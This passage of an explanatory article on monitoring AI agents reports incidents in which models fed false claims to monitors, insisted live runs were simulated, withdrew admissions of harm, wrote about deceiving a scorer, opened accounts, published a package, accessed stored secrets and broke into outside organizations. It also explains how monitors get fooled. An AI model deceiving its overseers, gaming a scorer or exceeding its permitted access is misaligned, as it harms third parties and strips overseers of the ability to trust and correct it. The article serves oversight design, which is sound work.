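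The monitor was itself a kind of confused deputy. Anthropic had given it the authority to raise an alarm or let an action pass, and it let the actions pass because the model it was checking gave it false information. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning, but a sincere mistake and a deliberate lie would have had the same effect on a monitor that accepted what it read.

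Ignoring a model's reasoning isn't a general solution. With the internal research model, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. When the monitor saw only the actions, it flagged nothing, perhaps because the harm was hard to recognize from them. OpenAI's agents also wrote very openly about trying to deceive the scorer, so a monitor that ignored their reasoning would have missed some of the clearest evidence.

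A developer could run one monitor with access to the model's reasoning and another without it, and investigate if either raised an alarm. This would have caught all three of Anthropic's incidents, but it would cost more and produce more false alarms. Checking a model's claims against independent evidence would also help. For example, records of network connections could have shown that Mythos 5 was on the real internet.

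When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm in the paused run, Anthropic asked it why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

A more specific question got more accurate answers from Opus 4.7. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission to access the real company's system, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that the permission did not cover one. A deputy who receives an unusual request could ask who gave permission and what it covers, then confirm the answer with that person.

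### Linking requests to actions

To detect that a model is using a deputy, a monitor needs to see what the model was allowed to do, what it asked for and what the deputy then did. Inside one organization, software can attach a task number to every message an agent sends and to every resulting action. An investigator who finds a suspicious payment can then look up which agent asked for it and what that agent was assigned to do.

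The number gets lost when the request passes through a person, as in the example of the deceived manager. The organization then has to match the agent's email to the manager's instruction by time, recipient and subject. A match is only a reason to look closer, because people often act shortly after reading a message that didn't affect their decision.

The records also have to be out of the agents' reach. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although OpenAI says the logs its monitors rely on were unaffected. According to Axios, the agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. OpenAI is adding independent layers of monitoring so a failure in one doesn't disable the rest.

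### Messages, accounts and people who complain

Messages to strangers and new accounts deserve special attention from a monitor, because an agent often needs one or the other to get others to act for it, and most assignments require neither. Mythos 5 began trying to open accounts more than 1,000 actions before it published its package on PyPI, so an alert about the first attempt would have come long before any outside system installed it.

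Some agents have legitimate reasons to write to strangers or open accounts, so the monitor needs a description of the assignment. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of each exercise and to have the monitors watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout. If the model goes beyond that scope, the monitor should end the exercise and alert a person.

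The people an agent approaches may notice a problem first. A user publicly warned about the malware on GitHub while AISI's agent was still running, but AISI learned of the run from its own alert. The user had no obvious way to find out who was responsible for the agent. Hugging Face was in a similar position, and the two companies did not connect their investigations until four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

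Developers could shorten this delay by giving outsiders a place to report suspicious agents and by keeping a searchable record of the accounts and addresses their agents use. If OpenAI had compared such a record with Hugging Face's evidence on July 17, when the companies were already in contact, it might have recognized its own agents three days sooner. Outside reports can't replace monitoring, though. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, and people who don't know they were deceived have no reason to report it.

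### The power to stop a run

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It expects them to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the staff who investigated on June 27 would have needed a reason to let the run continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

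The Decoder reports that the agents carried out about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days at Hugging Face, an average of about 290 an hour. If notification and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, the agents could take that many more actions before anyone stopped them. That delay may be tolerable early in a long campaign, when most actions are exploratory, but it would be too long if the next action were an email that persuaded someone to send money. A monitor has to hold requests like that before they are sent, as Anthropic's live monitor holds an action.

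Stopping also delays work. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests, and it paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. Some training environments were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. Such delays give a company a reason to decide that warnings are false. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. It is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

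### Privacy

Linking agents' requests to the actions that follow could easily turn into surveillance of employees. To trace how an agent influenced a manager, a company might want to read the manager's email, chats and call records. A narrower system would keep only the messages that agents send and a log of consequential actions such as payments and code releases. It could connect an agent's email to a payment without storing what employees write to each other. But it would miss the connection if the manager repeated the agent's story to a colleague who then made the payment.

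Customers have similar concerns about AI companies. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic does not keep the customer's data. This protects confidential work but removes the records that a later search would need. Anthropic was able to find its own incidents up to seven months later because it still had the transcripts. Without transcripts, an incident that the live monitor missed would probably be discovered only if the customer or the deputy noticed it.
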